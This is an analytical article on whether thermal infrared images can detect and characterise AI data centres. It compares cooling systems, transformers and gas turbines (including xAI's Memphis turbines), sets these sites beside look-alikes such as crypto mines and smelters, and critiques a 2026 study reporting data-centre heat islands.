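In cold weather the vapour often condenses into a visible plume. The droplets absorb and emit thermal infrared, so a thick plume hides the fans beneath it and the camera records the plume's temperature instead.

One building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how compact cooling towers can be. According to Epoch AI, it has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 210 MW, which closely matches a permit document. The 14 fan openings cover about 330 square metres in total, so 100 MW would need about 160 square metres of openings. The table compares such towers with dry coolers on the 20 °C night. The dry cooler area is scaled up from the 10 MW example, and real units may be more compact.

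| Removing 100 MW | Dry coolers | Cooling towers |
|---|---|---|
| Warm area from above | 5,000 m² | 160 m² |
| Temperature above surroundings | 15 K | 6 K |
| Extra radiation | 435 kW | about 6 kW |
| Share of heat load | 0.4% | 0.006% |
| Equivalent number of HotSat-2 pixels | about 400 | about 13 |
| Warming if one Landsat pixel contains it all | 7.5 K | 0.1 K |
| Water evaporated | none | about 34 kg per second |

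The dry coolers radiate nearly 80 times as much extra power as the towers, although both remove the same heat. If the casing around the tower fans were equally warm and doubled the radiating area, the ratio would still be about 40. Landsat's sensor could barely detect the towers, and ordinary temperature differences between roofs would hide their signal. HotSat-2 would have a better chance, but the 6 K contrast is only about three times its expected noise, and each fan opening is less than two pixels wide.

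Identifying the type of cooling correctly is essential, and experienced analysts have got it wrong. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. A thermal image from a mild night might have revealed the mistake, because condensers under heavy load should be noticeably warmer than towers, but this needs testing at a known site.

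Some sites use both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists identified both at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. If each removed half the heat, the chillers would still dominate a thermal image.

### Walls, water and heating pipes

Some data centres draw outside air straight through the hall. Fans push it past the servers, which warm it by perhaps 15 K, and it leaves through slatted openings in the walls or roof. Removing 100 MW takes about 6,600 kilograms of air per second, which requires about 1,500 square metres of openings at an exhaust speed of 4 metres per second. Openings of that size would make a strong signal on a roof. In a wall, the warm slats are vertical, so a camera directly overhead does not record them. From 30 degrees off vertical, an opening 5 metres tall appears only 2.5 metres tall, which is less than the width of a HotSat-2 pixel.

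Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious fans outside, may belong to this group. Their cooling is hard to analyse from above, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its cooling model.

Outside air alone is impractical for cooling the densest racks. According to NVIDIA, cooling a 120 kW rack this way would require air that is below freezing or moving at nearly gale speed. But manufacturers still sell less dense air-cooled systems. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (Yang, 2025) lists an air-cooled server with eight recent GPUs that draws about 14.5 kW. An AI hall with a few such servers per rack could use air cooling throughout.

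Discharging heat into a river, lake or sea moves the warm surface away from the building. Pumps draw in cold water, pass it through heat exchangers and return it warmer. Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water per second if the water warms by 10 K. Epoch AI mentions rivers only in a note, as a third option after cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. It adds that warm discharges can harm aquatic wildlife and that the US regulates them under the Clean Water Act.

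Cooling with lake or river water could produce by far the largest thermal signal. A lake surface loses roughly 35 watts per square metre for each kelvin of warming, through evaporation, contact with the air and radiation. A lake shedding 100 MW might therefore warm by 1 K over about 3 square kilometres, or nearly 300 Landsat pixels. The extra radiation would be about 16 MW, nearly 40 times that from the dry coolers. But the same heat would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres per second by only 0.24 K once mixed. An analyst would also need to connect the warm water with a building that might be some distance away.

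A heating network carries the data centre's heat through insulated pipes, usually underground, to buildings, where it eventually escapes. If each home takes 5 kW on a cold day, 100 MW can heat 20,000 homes. These homes would look much as they did before, because the heat replaces heat from boilers and does not make the rooms warmer. A thermal image would show little warmth at the data centre as long as the network took all the heat. Homes need far less heating in summer, so operators still need other cooling equipment. NVIDIA presents heating nearby buildings as a potential benefit of liquid cooling but gives no example.

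### Warm-water cooling

Direct liquid cooling, which runs liquid through metal plates on the chips, can deliver heat to the outdoor equipment at a higher temperature. Air-cooled servers usually need fairly cool air, so on a warm day a chiller has to raise their heat above the outdoor temperature. Liquid-cooled chips can work with liquid that is already warmer than most outdoor air when it reaches them.

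Coolant leaves NVIDIA's 2025 and 2026 systems at similar temperatures. For the 2025 GB300, Yang specifies a flow of about 1,000 litres per minute, supplied at 40 °C, for a group of 576 GPUs whose racks draw 1.1 MW. The liquid absorbs 87 per cent of the heat, so it must leave about 14 K warmer, at roughly 54 °C. Air carries away the other 13 per cent, down from 20 per cent in the earlier GB200. For the 2026 Rubin generation, NVIDIA gives a supply temperature of up to 45 °C and an exit temperature of about 55 °C, with liquid absorbing all the heat.

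Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* quotes Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, saying that the new Vera Rubin system takes water at "the same temperature, 45 degrees C" as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell. The 40 °C in Yang's slides is probably a condition for calculating the flow, and 45 °C the upper limit, so the difference does not mean that the permitted temperature rose by 5 degrees in a year. The power has changed more than the temperature. NVIDIA's design guide allows for 227 kW from a Vera Rubin rack at its highest power setting.

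Huang concluded that data centres need no water chillers at 45 °C. NVIDIA's director of data centre cooling said in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* that some climates might need them for perhaps 1 per cent of the year. According to the NVIDIA design guide, a site in Ireland may need supplementary cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year, with full mechanical cooling in the hottest conditions. The guide also includes a separate, cooler loop for air-cooled support equipment. Chillers should become fewer and run less often, but some will probably remain, even at sites with the newest racks.

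The dry coolers that replace chillers could be hotter than chiller coils. NVIDIA describes a coolant distribution unit that transfers heat to the building's water with a temperature difference of 5 K. If coolant leaves the racks at 55 °C and must return at 45 °C, the water reaches the outdoor coils at about 50 °C and leaves at about 40 °C. On a 10 °C night, the coils would be 30 to 40 K hotter than the air, compared with 10 to 20 K for a typical chiller. On a 35 °C afternoon, they would be only 5 to 15 K hotter.

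These are coil temperatures, and the surfaces a satellite records would be cooler. Running the fans more slowly saves electricity but keeps the whole loop hot. Hotter coils can be smaller for the same load, so warm-water cooling need not increase the total extra radiation. Warm-water cooling should help HotSat-2 more than Landsat, but no measurement has yet shown by how much.

### Electrical equipment and on-site power

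A large transformer turns about half a per cent of the power passing through it into heat, or about 0.5 MW at 100 MW. This heat leaves through a small tank and its radiators, which under heavy load can be 30 to 50 K hotter than the air. A transformer may therefore look hotter than a cooling unit that sheds several times as much heat. The transformer also stays slightly warm when no computers are running, because keeping its core magnetised takes some power.

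SatVu says its satellite image of a large American data centre shows distinct heat signatures from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, it tells investors that every rooftop chiller, substation and cooling plant has its own thermal signal. These are a vendor's claims, but they fit the physics. A warm transformer shows that the electrical supply is live, but an analyst would still need to know which buildings it serves.

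Gas turbines can appear brighter in thermal images than anything else on the site. A small turbine converts perhaps 35 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity, and nearly all the rest leaves as hot exhaust. Generating 100 MW releases about 190 MW of waste heat, almost twice what the computers using that electricity would give off.

The exhaust is also far hotter than any cooling unit. The inside of an exhaust stack at 700 K (about 430 °C) would radiate about 450 times as much at 4.5 micrometres as ground at 300 K, and 14 times as much at 11 micrometres. One square metre of this surface would make a HotSat-2 pixel read about 180 °C. It would warm a Landsat pixel by only 0.1 K, partly because the pixel is so large and partly because Landsat measures longer wavelengths.

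Backup diesel generators are usually off, so they give no comparable signal except during tests and power cuts. Heaters often keep the engines ready to start, which may leave them a little warm.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

The best-documented use of thermal images at an AI site concerns its power supply, and the images were taken from an aircraft. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives a timeline of the dispute over the site's turbines. The centre represents groups opposed to the turbines, so it is not a neutral observer.

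xAI began installing gas turbines at Colossus soon after the announcement of the project in June 2024. In August the centre asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. (The Federation of American Scientists instead dates permits for 15 temporary turbines to 2024.)

Aerial photographs taken on 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts their combined capacity at 422 MW, almost the same as that of a 425 MW public gas plant in nearby Brownsville.

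Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that xAI had told him it was running only 15 turbines. The photographs could not show whether this was true, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. The centre and SouthWings flew again in April with a thermal camera. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

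The centre gave no temperatures, but its conclusion is convincing. The exhaust of a working turbine is hundreds of degrees hotter than that of an idle one, so the camera did not need to be accurate. The two cold turbines also provided a comparison under the same conditions. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, so a few of the 33 might have been switched off shortly before the flight, but it is very unlikely that 18 of them were.

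The images did not show how much electricity the turbines were producing. At an average capacity of about 12 MW each, 33 turbines could supply nearly 400 MW. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the local utility said in May the site was also receiving 150 MW from the grid. The site's expected capacity was about 300 MW, so many of the turbines were probably running well below full power or serving as a reserve.

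In June the centre gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI then removed the turbines that its permit application did not cover, and on 2 July the county approved the other 15. The Health Department said xAI had met all the applicable rules and would fit equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, Tri-State Defender reported. The centre objected that the county was letting companies run turbines without permits as long as they called them temporary. In a satellite image from 19 October, the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines, fewer than the permit allowed.

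In December 2025, after the turbines had gone, the local air pollution board dismissed the centre's appeal as moot. The following month, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits.

By then xAI was running turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. The news organisation Floodlight filmed them with a thermal drone in late January 2026, and its *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that they were running without the required state permit nearly two weeks after the federal agency's statement. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March, and the NAACP sued in April. Its complaint lists at least 27 turbines totalling 495 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data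 center pollution* put the number at 59 in July. On 30 October a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, and allowed the case to proceed.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts could also have used satellite photographs to count the turbines in Memphis. Checking which ones were hot would have been harder in April 2025, because HotSat-1 had failed and HotSat-2 was not yet in orbit. If each working turbine had one square metre of exhaust opening at 700 K and all of them fell within one Landsat pixel, 33 would have warmed the pixel by about 3 K and 15 by about 1.3 K. An analyst could not have distinguished these cases without knowing the exact size and temperature of the openings. HotSat-2 could probably distinguish them today if the exhausts were more than two or three pixels apart.

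## How does a GPU-dense site look beside other high-load buildings?

Few things outdoors are as hot as turbine exhaust, but moderately warm cooling equipment is common. Hospitals, cold stores, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines (halls or containers of computers that earn digital money by guessing the answers to numerical puzzles) all have it. A thermal image can distinguish accelerators from these other sites only if their heat differs in amount, temperature or arrangement. The difference is large inside the building, but most of it is lost by the time the heat gets outside.

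### Dense racks, ordinary buildings

An NVL72 rack draws about 120 kW, roughly 15 times the 7.8 kW of a typical rack. But a satellite records the whole building, and a dense rack needs a lot of building space around it. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* lists a capacity of 120 MW for each of the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene. Crusoe, the developer, gives a total floor area of about 4 million square feet for the campus's eight buildings, an average of about 46,000 square metres each. At that average, each of the first two buildings has a capacity of about 2.6 kW per square metre of floor area, compared with about 200 kW per square metre of an NVL72 rack's footprint.

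SynMax, which sells monitoring of energy sites, also writes that one building can hold up to 50,000 GB200 NVL72 units. These must be single GPUs, because 50,000 racks would draw 6,000 MW. Fifty thousand GPUs fill about 700 racks, or one rack for every 65 square metres of floor. Transformers, switchgear, batteries, pumps and pipes take up much of the remaining floor, and they need more room as the power rises, even when they serve few racks.

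If each rack in an ordinary data centre is assumed to account for 7 square metres of building, including aisles and support rooms, then at 7.8 kW per rack and the average PUE of 1.52, the building gives off about 1.7 kW per square metre. The GPU racks draw fifteen times as much power as ordinary racks, but their building gives off only about one and a half times as much heat per square metre. At 5 square metres per ordinary rack, that difference would nearly disappear.

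Cryptocurrency mines can be much denser than either. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US government's energy statistics agency, notes that operators often stack the machines in containers. If a 12-metre container holds 250 machines of 3.3 kW each, it gives off about 0.8 MW of heat from 29 square metres, or 28 kW per square metre. An analyst who used the highest heat per square metre to identify the AI cluster would pick the mine instead.

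Heat per square metre rules out buildings that use little power for their size. A hospital gives off perhaps 0.08 kW per square metre, and a warehouse 0.01 kW. To reach a load of 10 MW, an AI building would need about 4,000 square metres, a hospital 125,000 and a warehouse a million.

### Flares, furnaces and VIIRS Nightfire

Refineries and steelworks are also easy to rule out, because their flares and furnaces are so hot. VIIRS Nightfire, a program run at the Colorado School of Mines, uses this heat to monitor industrial sites worldwide every night, with records going back to 2012. Its data come from the VIIRS cameras on American weather satellites. The pixels in the channels it uses are 742 metres wide directly below the satellite and 1.6 kilometres wide at the edge of the image.

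Four of these channels, at wavelengths from about 0.9 to 2.2 micrometres, record reflected sunlight by day. At night they record little except sensor noise, so a flare stands out. The software flags any pixel that exceeds the average by more than four standard deviations, then fits Planck's law to the readings at several wavelengths. The fitted curve's peak wavelength gives the source's temperature, and the curve's height gives the source's area. The Stefan-Boltzmann law converts these into megawatts.

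Most Nightfire detections are burning vegetation, which the researchers remove by keeping only places where heat recurs. *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (2023) describes the resulting catalogue of about 20,000 sites in 143 countries. Two thirds are flares at oil and gas fields. Flares mostly burn at 1,500 to 2,200 K, while the most common temperature for metalworks, chiefly steel mills, is 1,084 K. Cement factories are among the coolest, at under 1,000 K. Data centres are not among the catalogue's nine main types of site.

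Nightfire can detect flares but not cooling units because cooling units emit so little at 1.6 micrometres. At that wavelength, a square metre of flare at 1,800 K emits more than ten billion times as much as a square metre of cooling unit at 315 K (42 °C). Nightfire can detect a flare of about a quarter of a square metre. A surface at 315 K would have to cover roughly 4,000 square kilometres to emit as much at 1.6 micrometres, and a pixel covers only about half a square kilometre.

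Nightfire also uses two mid-wave channels, at 3.7 and 4.05 micrometres, which do record surfaces at everyday temperatures. A small fire raises the 3.7-micrometre reading more than the other, so the software looks for pixels where the two readings depart from their usual relationship. Suppose one pixel contains a 1,000 MW site with 50,000 square metres of cooling equipment, 15 K warmer than the ground. Both channels would read about 1.7 K warmer and differ by only about 0.05 K, so the software would treat the pixel as slightly warm ground.

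*VIIRS Nightfire (VNF)* (Elvidge, 2025) describes a newer version of Nightfire that separates the hotter and cooler parts of a source. This should help with industrial sites that combine flares and furnaces, but it can't recover radiation that the short-wavelength channels didn't receive. Even gas turbines may go undetected. Nightfire needs about 53 square metres of hot surface to detect a source at 700 K, and the 33 turbines in Memphis would have provided a total of 33 square metres if each had an exhaust opening of one square metre.

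The catalogue is more useful for ruling sites out. A warm site that coincides with a Nightfire source is probably not a data centre. A sharper camera can then show which part of the plant is hot. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) describes HotSat-1 images of the Al Zour refinery in Kuwait, where the flare stack was still active two weeks after a fire had shut the refinery down.

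An AI site has nothing that hot unless it generates its own power, and even then the generators may be elsewhere. The gas turbines that power Colossus 2, for example, are across the state line from the servers. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that its thermal footage showed 15 of them running. In a thermal image, the turbines would look like a small gas power station, and nothing in the image would link them to the servers.

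### The sites side by side

Few figures in the table come from measurements at a named building. Those marked "typical" are common engineering values, and those marked "calculated" depend on assumptions about area, airflow or load.

| Site | Heat per m² of building | Hottest outdoor parts | Arrangement of warm parts | Daily pattern | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 2.6 kW | Cooling coils 10–40 K above the air | Long rows of units beside or on top of large halls | Day and night | Load from SynMax, area from Crusoe; temperatures calculated |
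| Ordinary data centre | 1.7 kW | Chillers 10–20 K above the air, cooling towers about 6 K | Rows or groups on roofs and in yards | Day and night | Rack power and PUE from Donnellan and colleagues; the rest typical or calculated |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 28 kW in containers | Exhaust openings 15–25 K above the air | Parallel rows of containers or long sheds | Day and night, with cuts at peak demand | Containers and cuts from EIA; heat calculated, temperatures typical |
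| Warehouse | 0.01 kW | Roof within about 1 K of similar roofs at night | A few small units | Mostly working hours | Typical |
| Cold store | 0.05 kW | Condensers 10–15 K above the air | One group of units near the machine room | Day and night, more on hot afternoons | Typical |
| Hospital | 0.08 kW | Boiler flues at 100–200 °C, but very small | Scattered units on several roofs | Day and night, higher by day | Typical |
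| Refinery | Mostly open-air plant | Flares at 1,500–2,200 K | Stacks, furnaces and tanks over a wide area | Day and night, with varying flares | *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* |
| Steelworks with an electric furnace | 5 kW while melting | Around 1,084 K | A few very hot spots | Batches of about an hour | Temperature from the Nightfire catalogue; heat calculated for 100 MW in a 20,000 m² hall |
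| Aluminium smelter | 6 kW | Roof vents 20–40 K above the air | Very long parallel halls | Day and night, very steady | Heat calculated for one 1.7 MW vat per 150 m², half of it lost as heat; temperatures typical |

A cold store has cooling equipment but not the high load of a GPU-dense site. Its roof should be slightly colder than neighbouring roofs. If the store is at −20 °C and the outside air is at 20 °C, a roof insulated like the server hall's lets in 10 watts of heat per square metre, which cools its outer surface by 0.4 K in a light wind. This difference is as hard to measure as the warmth leaking out of a data centre.

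Among heavy industries, an aluminium smelter most resembles a data centre. It passes electric current through hundreds of vats of molten salt, in parallel halls that may be a kilometre long. It draws hundreds of megawatts day and night, because the salt freezes after several hours without power. The salt is kept indoors at about 960 °C, so a satellite records only warm roofs and vents. At 3.5 metres per pixel, the warm areas should form continuous lines along the ridges of the halls, whereas a data centre's cooling units form rows of separate rectangles. At 100 metres per pixel, both sites would appear as warm smudges.

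Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and AI sites also compete for the same places, because they all need a lot of electricity. Two of the biggest American mines are on the site of a former aluminium smelter at Rockdale, Texas, and each may need up to 500 MW, according to EIA. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* includes a planned AI site in Milam County, which contains Rockdale. An analyst who looked for warm buildings beside large substations would find all three.

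### How common the look-alikes are

EIA had identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States by early 2024. It estimated that 101 of them had a combined maximum demand of 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average. A site with nearly 70,000 H100s would also draw about 100 MW. Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, by comparison, lists 99 sites worldwide.

The agency compiled its list from trade publications, company reports, news articles, web searches and letters that mining firms had sent to members of Congress. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines, in 21 states. It planned a compulsory monthly survey to improve on this but later discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still relies on the 2024 count and warns that the map of the 52 mines is not a complete inventory. A foreign analyst is unlikely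 to have a reliable list to check warm buildings against, since even an energy agency has this much trouble listing mines in its own country.

Some mines are also secret. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, and many miners left, but the Congressional Research Service reports that some apparently continued illegally. By one index, China still had 21 per cent of major Bitcoin mining in December 2021. Illegal miners have reason to disguise their buildings and electricity use, as would the owner of an undeclared AI cluster. An undeclared building that gives off 50 MW is therefore suspicious, but this is not evidence that it houses AI.

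Large conventional data centres are even more numerous. Brownstein reports in *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* that a Harvard-led study used satellite images to list 403 American hyperscale data centres, the class that serves cloud computing and AI. Together they used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of 19 to 28 MW each. A cluster of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s would fall in or near that range. Some of the 403 contain accelerators, but a load of 20 MW does not show which ones.

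### The image of the Rockdale mine

In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a large American data centre, which is a bitcoin mine at Rockdale rather than an AI cluster. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres, and SatVu used the pattern of warmth at the chillers, transformers and electrical yards to infer which parts of the site were active. In an article for investors the following month, SatVu said the heat in the electrical yard shows exactly which substation units are under load.

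The first inference is reasonable. A row of cooling units or a large transformer fills several pixels, so an analyst can compare warm rows with cold ones in the same image, where many of the camera's errors cancel. But SatVu published no temperatures and no record of the mine's power use at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether a dark row was switched off, lightly loaded or just made of bare metal. The claim about substation units is weaker, because even a transformer without a load stays slightly warm.

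SatVu also presented the image as showing activity in near real time, although it gave no capture date. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, which failed in December 2023, so it was at least about two years old. SatVu had no working satellite when it released the image. In its investor article, the company still promised round-the-clock oversight in any weather, which clouds make impossible.

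SatVu did not name the mine's owner. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, suggests it is Riot Platforms and says the company's Rockdale mine consumes 700 MW. The town has two large mines, so this is a plausible guess. Even if it is right, the 700 MW figure describes the mine as a whole, not what it was drawing when the satellite passed over, so the image cannot be used to calibrate heat against power.

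### Thermal images of AI sites

Satellite operators have published very few images of AI sites since then. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the first HotSat-2 images, which show two oil refineries and a plant that liquefies natural gas. The HotSat-2 image from Abilene on UP42's website probably shows Stargate, which would make it an exception.

Free Landsat images exist for nearly every data centre, but they are hard to interpret. Friedland (2025) used Landsat 8 images from the first half of 2022 to examine QTS Atlanta 1, a data centre that he does not identify as an AI site. It was visibly warmer than its surroundings, which he took as a sign of the excess heat it emits. But Landsat normally passes over in mid-morning, when a large dark roof is warm anyway, and Friedland does not give temperatures or compare the site with a similar building without servers. Harper (2026)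 reports in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* that satellites recorded minimal warming at night at 12 data centres near Tokyo.

The clearest published thermal images of cooling equipment at an AI site come from a drone that SynMax flew over Stargate Abilene in late 2025. They show that every heat exchanger module at the first two buildings was warm, with a similar temperature pattern across each row. At the next two buildings, workers were still installing the modules. The images are convincing evidence that the first two buildings were giving off heat. A sharp satellite image should also show the same long, regular rows of modules.

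SynMax calls the heat definitive evidence of AI workloads running on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, but the camera could not have shown the workload or the chip type. SynMax took the chip type from Crusoe's announcement, and cryptocurrency mining machines drawing the same power would have warmed the same heat exchangers to the same temperature. SynMax's account also describes the outdoor equipment as air-cooled chillers in one passage and as dry coolers in another.

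### Can heat alone identify accelerators?

Suppose three sites each have to remove 100 MW of heat, one from accelerators, one from ordinary servers and one from cryptocurrency mining machines. If all three use the same dry coolers, they produce the same thermal signal, whatever chips they run. Replacing the dry coolers with cooling towers could weaken that signal by a factor of nearly 80.

Liquid cooling is the one physical difference that might still show outdoors. On a cool night, the coils of a dry cooler fed with warm water could be roughly 20 K hotter than those of a typical chiller, and HotSat-2 could probably measure that difference. Many new AI sites are likely to use equipment that would show this difference. Epoch AI reports that at least six of the seven American Stargate sites are due to have closed-loop liquid cooling that evaporates no water.

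Unusually hot coils would be only weak evidence of accelerators. Some cryptocurrency mines also cool their machines with liquid and release the heat through dry coolers, and a small, heavily loaded chiller can run as hot as a large dry cooler with fast fans. Cool equipment would not rule out accelerators either, since Amazon houses many of its chips in halls with no obvious outdoor fans. No one appears to have compared coil temperatures at many known sites of each kind in similar weather, which would be necessary to determine how strong the evidence is.

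These categories can overlap and change over time. Early bitcoin miners used GPUs before switching to specialised chips, which the Congressional Research Service dates to 2013. Miners of Ether, another cryptocurrency, used GPUs until its network abandoned mining in September 2022, so a hall full of GPUs before then could have been a mine. More recently, mining companies such as Core Scientific have converted mines into AI data centres. If the new machines draw as much power as the old ones and the owner keeps the cooling equipment, the heat stays the same after the conversion.

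Thermal images could help more if analysts collected them over time, because miners often cut their consumption when electricity is scarce or expensive. According to EIA, they regularly take part in schemes that pay large users to do so. Miners who can stop at short notice also have little reason to buy the backup generators found at most data centres, although generators are easier to spot in an ordinary photograph than in a thermal image.

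## Do satellite temperature records show existing data centres?

Satellites have measured the temperature of the Earth's surface for decades, so records exist for thousands of places before and after a data centre opened. If waste heat raised the recorded temperatures, analysts could look for similar rises where nobody has announced a data centre. In March 2026 researchers reported such a rise, but it is far too large to come from the servers, and its cause is still unclear.

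### A step of two degrees

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) used surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 from MODIS, a camera on two NASA satellites. The data came on a grid of 500-metre squares. The researchers averaged the temperatures by month and removed seasonal changes and outliers. They kept the 8,472 data centres outside dense cities from a database of more than 11,000, because factories, roads and home heating also affect temperatures in built-up areas. After cleaning, they had 6,733 data points.

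For each site they calculated

ΔT = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) / k

where T₀ is the mean surface temperature in the month when the data centre began operating, and the other terms are the temperatures in the k months before. With a baseline of five years, the average rise was 2.07 °C. The smallest was 0.3 °C and the largest 9.1 °C, with the bulk of the sites between 1.5 and 2.4 °C. The warming also extended well beyond the sites. It was still 1 °C at a distance of 4.5 km, fell to 30 per cent of its full strength at 7 km, and disappeared at about 10 km. Some 343 million people live within that distance.

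The study has no control sites, meaning similar places with a new warehouse or no new building. Instead, Marinoni and colleagues point to three regions with many data centres and unusual warming: the Bajío in Mexico, Aragón in Spain, and the area around Teresina in Brazil. They assume heat from computing is the cause, and most of their proposed remedies would reduce data centres' energy use.

### Too little heat

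A simple energy calculation rules out waste heat as the cause. If a 100 MW data centre spread all its heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km, each square metre would receive 0.3 watts. Ground that is 2 K warmer radiates about 12 watts more per square metre, nearly 40 times that amount.

This comparison is a little unfair because the reported warming is 2 °C only at the site and weaker further out, but a calculation using the study's own distances gives a similar result. The reported warming is at least 1 °C within 4.5 km, so this circle of 64 square kilometres would radiate at least 370 MW more than before. Between 4.5 and 7 km the warming is at least 0.6 °C, which adds about 325 MW. The total is roughly 700 MW, or seven times the heat of a 100 MW site.

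Most of the sites are much smaller than that, at around 10 to 20 MW according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026). A 15 MW site would have to give off 46 times more heat than it does. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data centre industry, but the conclusion doesn't depend on his figure, since even a 100 MW site would give off far too little heat.

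Warm air above the ground would return some of the radiation the ground loses, but keeping that air warm would take even more heat. In a wind of 3 metres per second, warming just the lowest 100 metres of air by 1 K across a circle 9 km wide would take about 3,300 MW. A 100 MW data centre could warm that air by 0.03 K.

The blogger Andy Masley did a similar check for a smaller circle, 1.6 km in radius, where the study found about 1.5 °C of warming. He calculates that even if all the heat from a 100 MW site went into the ground there, it would cause slightly less warming than that. He assumes that 2 to 5 per cent of the heat is more realistic, which would warm the ground by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. That percentage is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if it were much higher.

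Sunlight, on the other hand, delivers about 50,000 MW at noon in summer to the area within 4.5 km of a data centre. If the ground absorbed a few per cent more of this, or used a few per cent less of it to evaporate water, the surface could warm by a degree.

### New roofs and paving

Masley attributes the warming to buildings and car parks being hotter than the grass they replace. He assumes a difference of 20 °C on a sunny day. The temperature of each grid square is an average, so 25,000 square metres of new roof and paving would raise the figure for a 500-metre square by 2 °C, and 112,500 square metres would raise it by 9 °C. Many data centre sites are that large, so this could account for both the average and the extreme warming at the sites themselves. Judge also thinks concrete roofs and car parks are enough to explain the warming.

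New surfaces are not enough to explain the warming several kilometres away. To warm a circle of 4.5 km radius by 1 °C, surfaces 20 °C hotter than grass would have to cover 5 per cent of it, or about 320 hectares, and more if the monthly averages include nights. A data centre might cover 10 or 20 hectares. Masley suggests that warehouses, roads, housing and power lines were built around the data centres in the same years. This clearly happened in some places. The Bajío attracted $37.6 billion of foreign investment between 2004 and 2019, nearly two thirds of it in manufacturing, and one group of solar farms near Zaragoza, in Aragón, covers 650 hectares. But 320 hectares of new building is unlikely to be typical of thousands of sites.

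The timing is even harder to explain. Marinoni and colleagues found a sudden step in temperature in the month when operations began. Construction should cause a more gradual change, because crews clear the land and put up the roof months before anyone switches on a server. The step should also be smaller when measured against only the previous 12 months, since part of the warming from construction would already have happened. But the average step is nearly the same, at 2.03 °C with a 12-month baseline and 2.12 °C with a 10-year one. Waste heat should also build up gradually, because operators usually fill a data centre with servers over months or years.

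Some of the opening dates are probably wrong. Judge traces the locations to Data Center Map, a commercial directory, and Masley notes that the directory warns users to treat its construction stages as only indicative. It is also unclear whether "operational" means the first working server or the end of construction. But wrong dates make the sudden step harder to explain. If the dates were off by a few months in either direction, the average over thousands of sites would rise gradually, even if each site warmed suddenly. The step would remain only if most of the errors were in the same direction.

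Masley says he can't explain the result. He wonders whether a hot square might blur into its neighbours, but blurring would only spread the existing warmth more thinly. A fault in the data processing is at least as likely as any physical cause, and the description of the temperature data gives some reason to suspect such a fault. According to Masley, the paper that Marinoni and colleagues cite for their worldwide 500-metre grid describes a European product with a 250-metre grid.

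The study also mislabels the sites as "AI hyperscalers". Most were ordinary data centres that opened before the AI boom, so even if the warming were real and came from servers, it would reveal very little about accelerators.

Marinoni and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these objections. When the study came out, they said they had filtered out seasonal effects, global warming and other influences, according to *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers* (Paddison, 2026). In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C*, Marinoni also said that the warming in the Bajío and Aragón couldn't otherwise be explained, while Chris Preist of the University of Bristol called for follow-up research to separate the heat of computation from the heat of the building, which sunlight also warms. Removing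 a global trend does not separate the two, because the data still include heat from the new roof.

### Surface temperature and air temperature

The study does not show that data centres were making life hotter for more than 340 million people, the claim in Paddison's report for CNN. It counts everyone who lives within 10 km of a site, and apparently counts some people several times where sites are close together. It also measures the temperature of the ground and roofs, while people mostly feel the temperature of the air.

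Surface temperature and air temperature can be very different. Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* that some surfaces are 20 to 30 °C hotter than the air on a clear day, while surfaces are often slightly cooler than the air at night. During the day, the hottest surfaces in a city are often not where the air is hottest. Satellite estimates of surface temperature in cities can also be wrong by 3 to 5 °C or more, partly because the software has to assume an emissivity for each mixture of materials. Averaging many images reduces random errors but does not remove a permanent error from a new roof.

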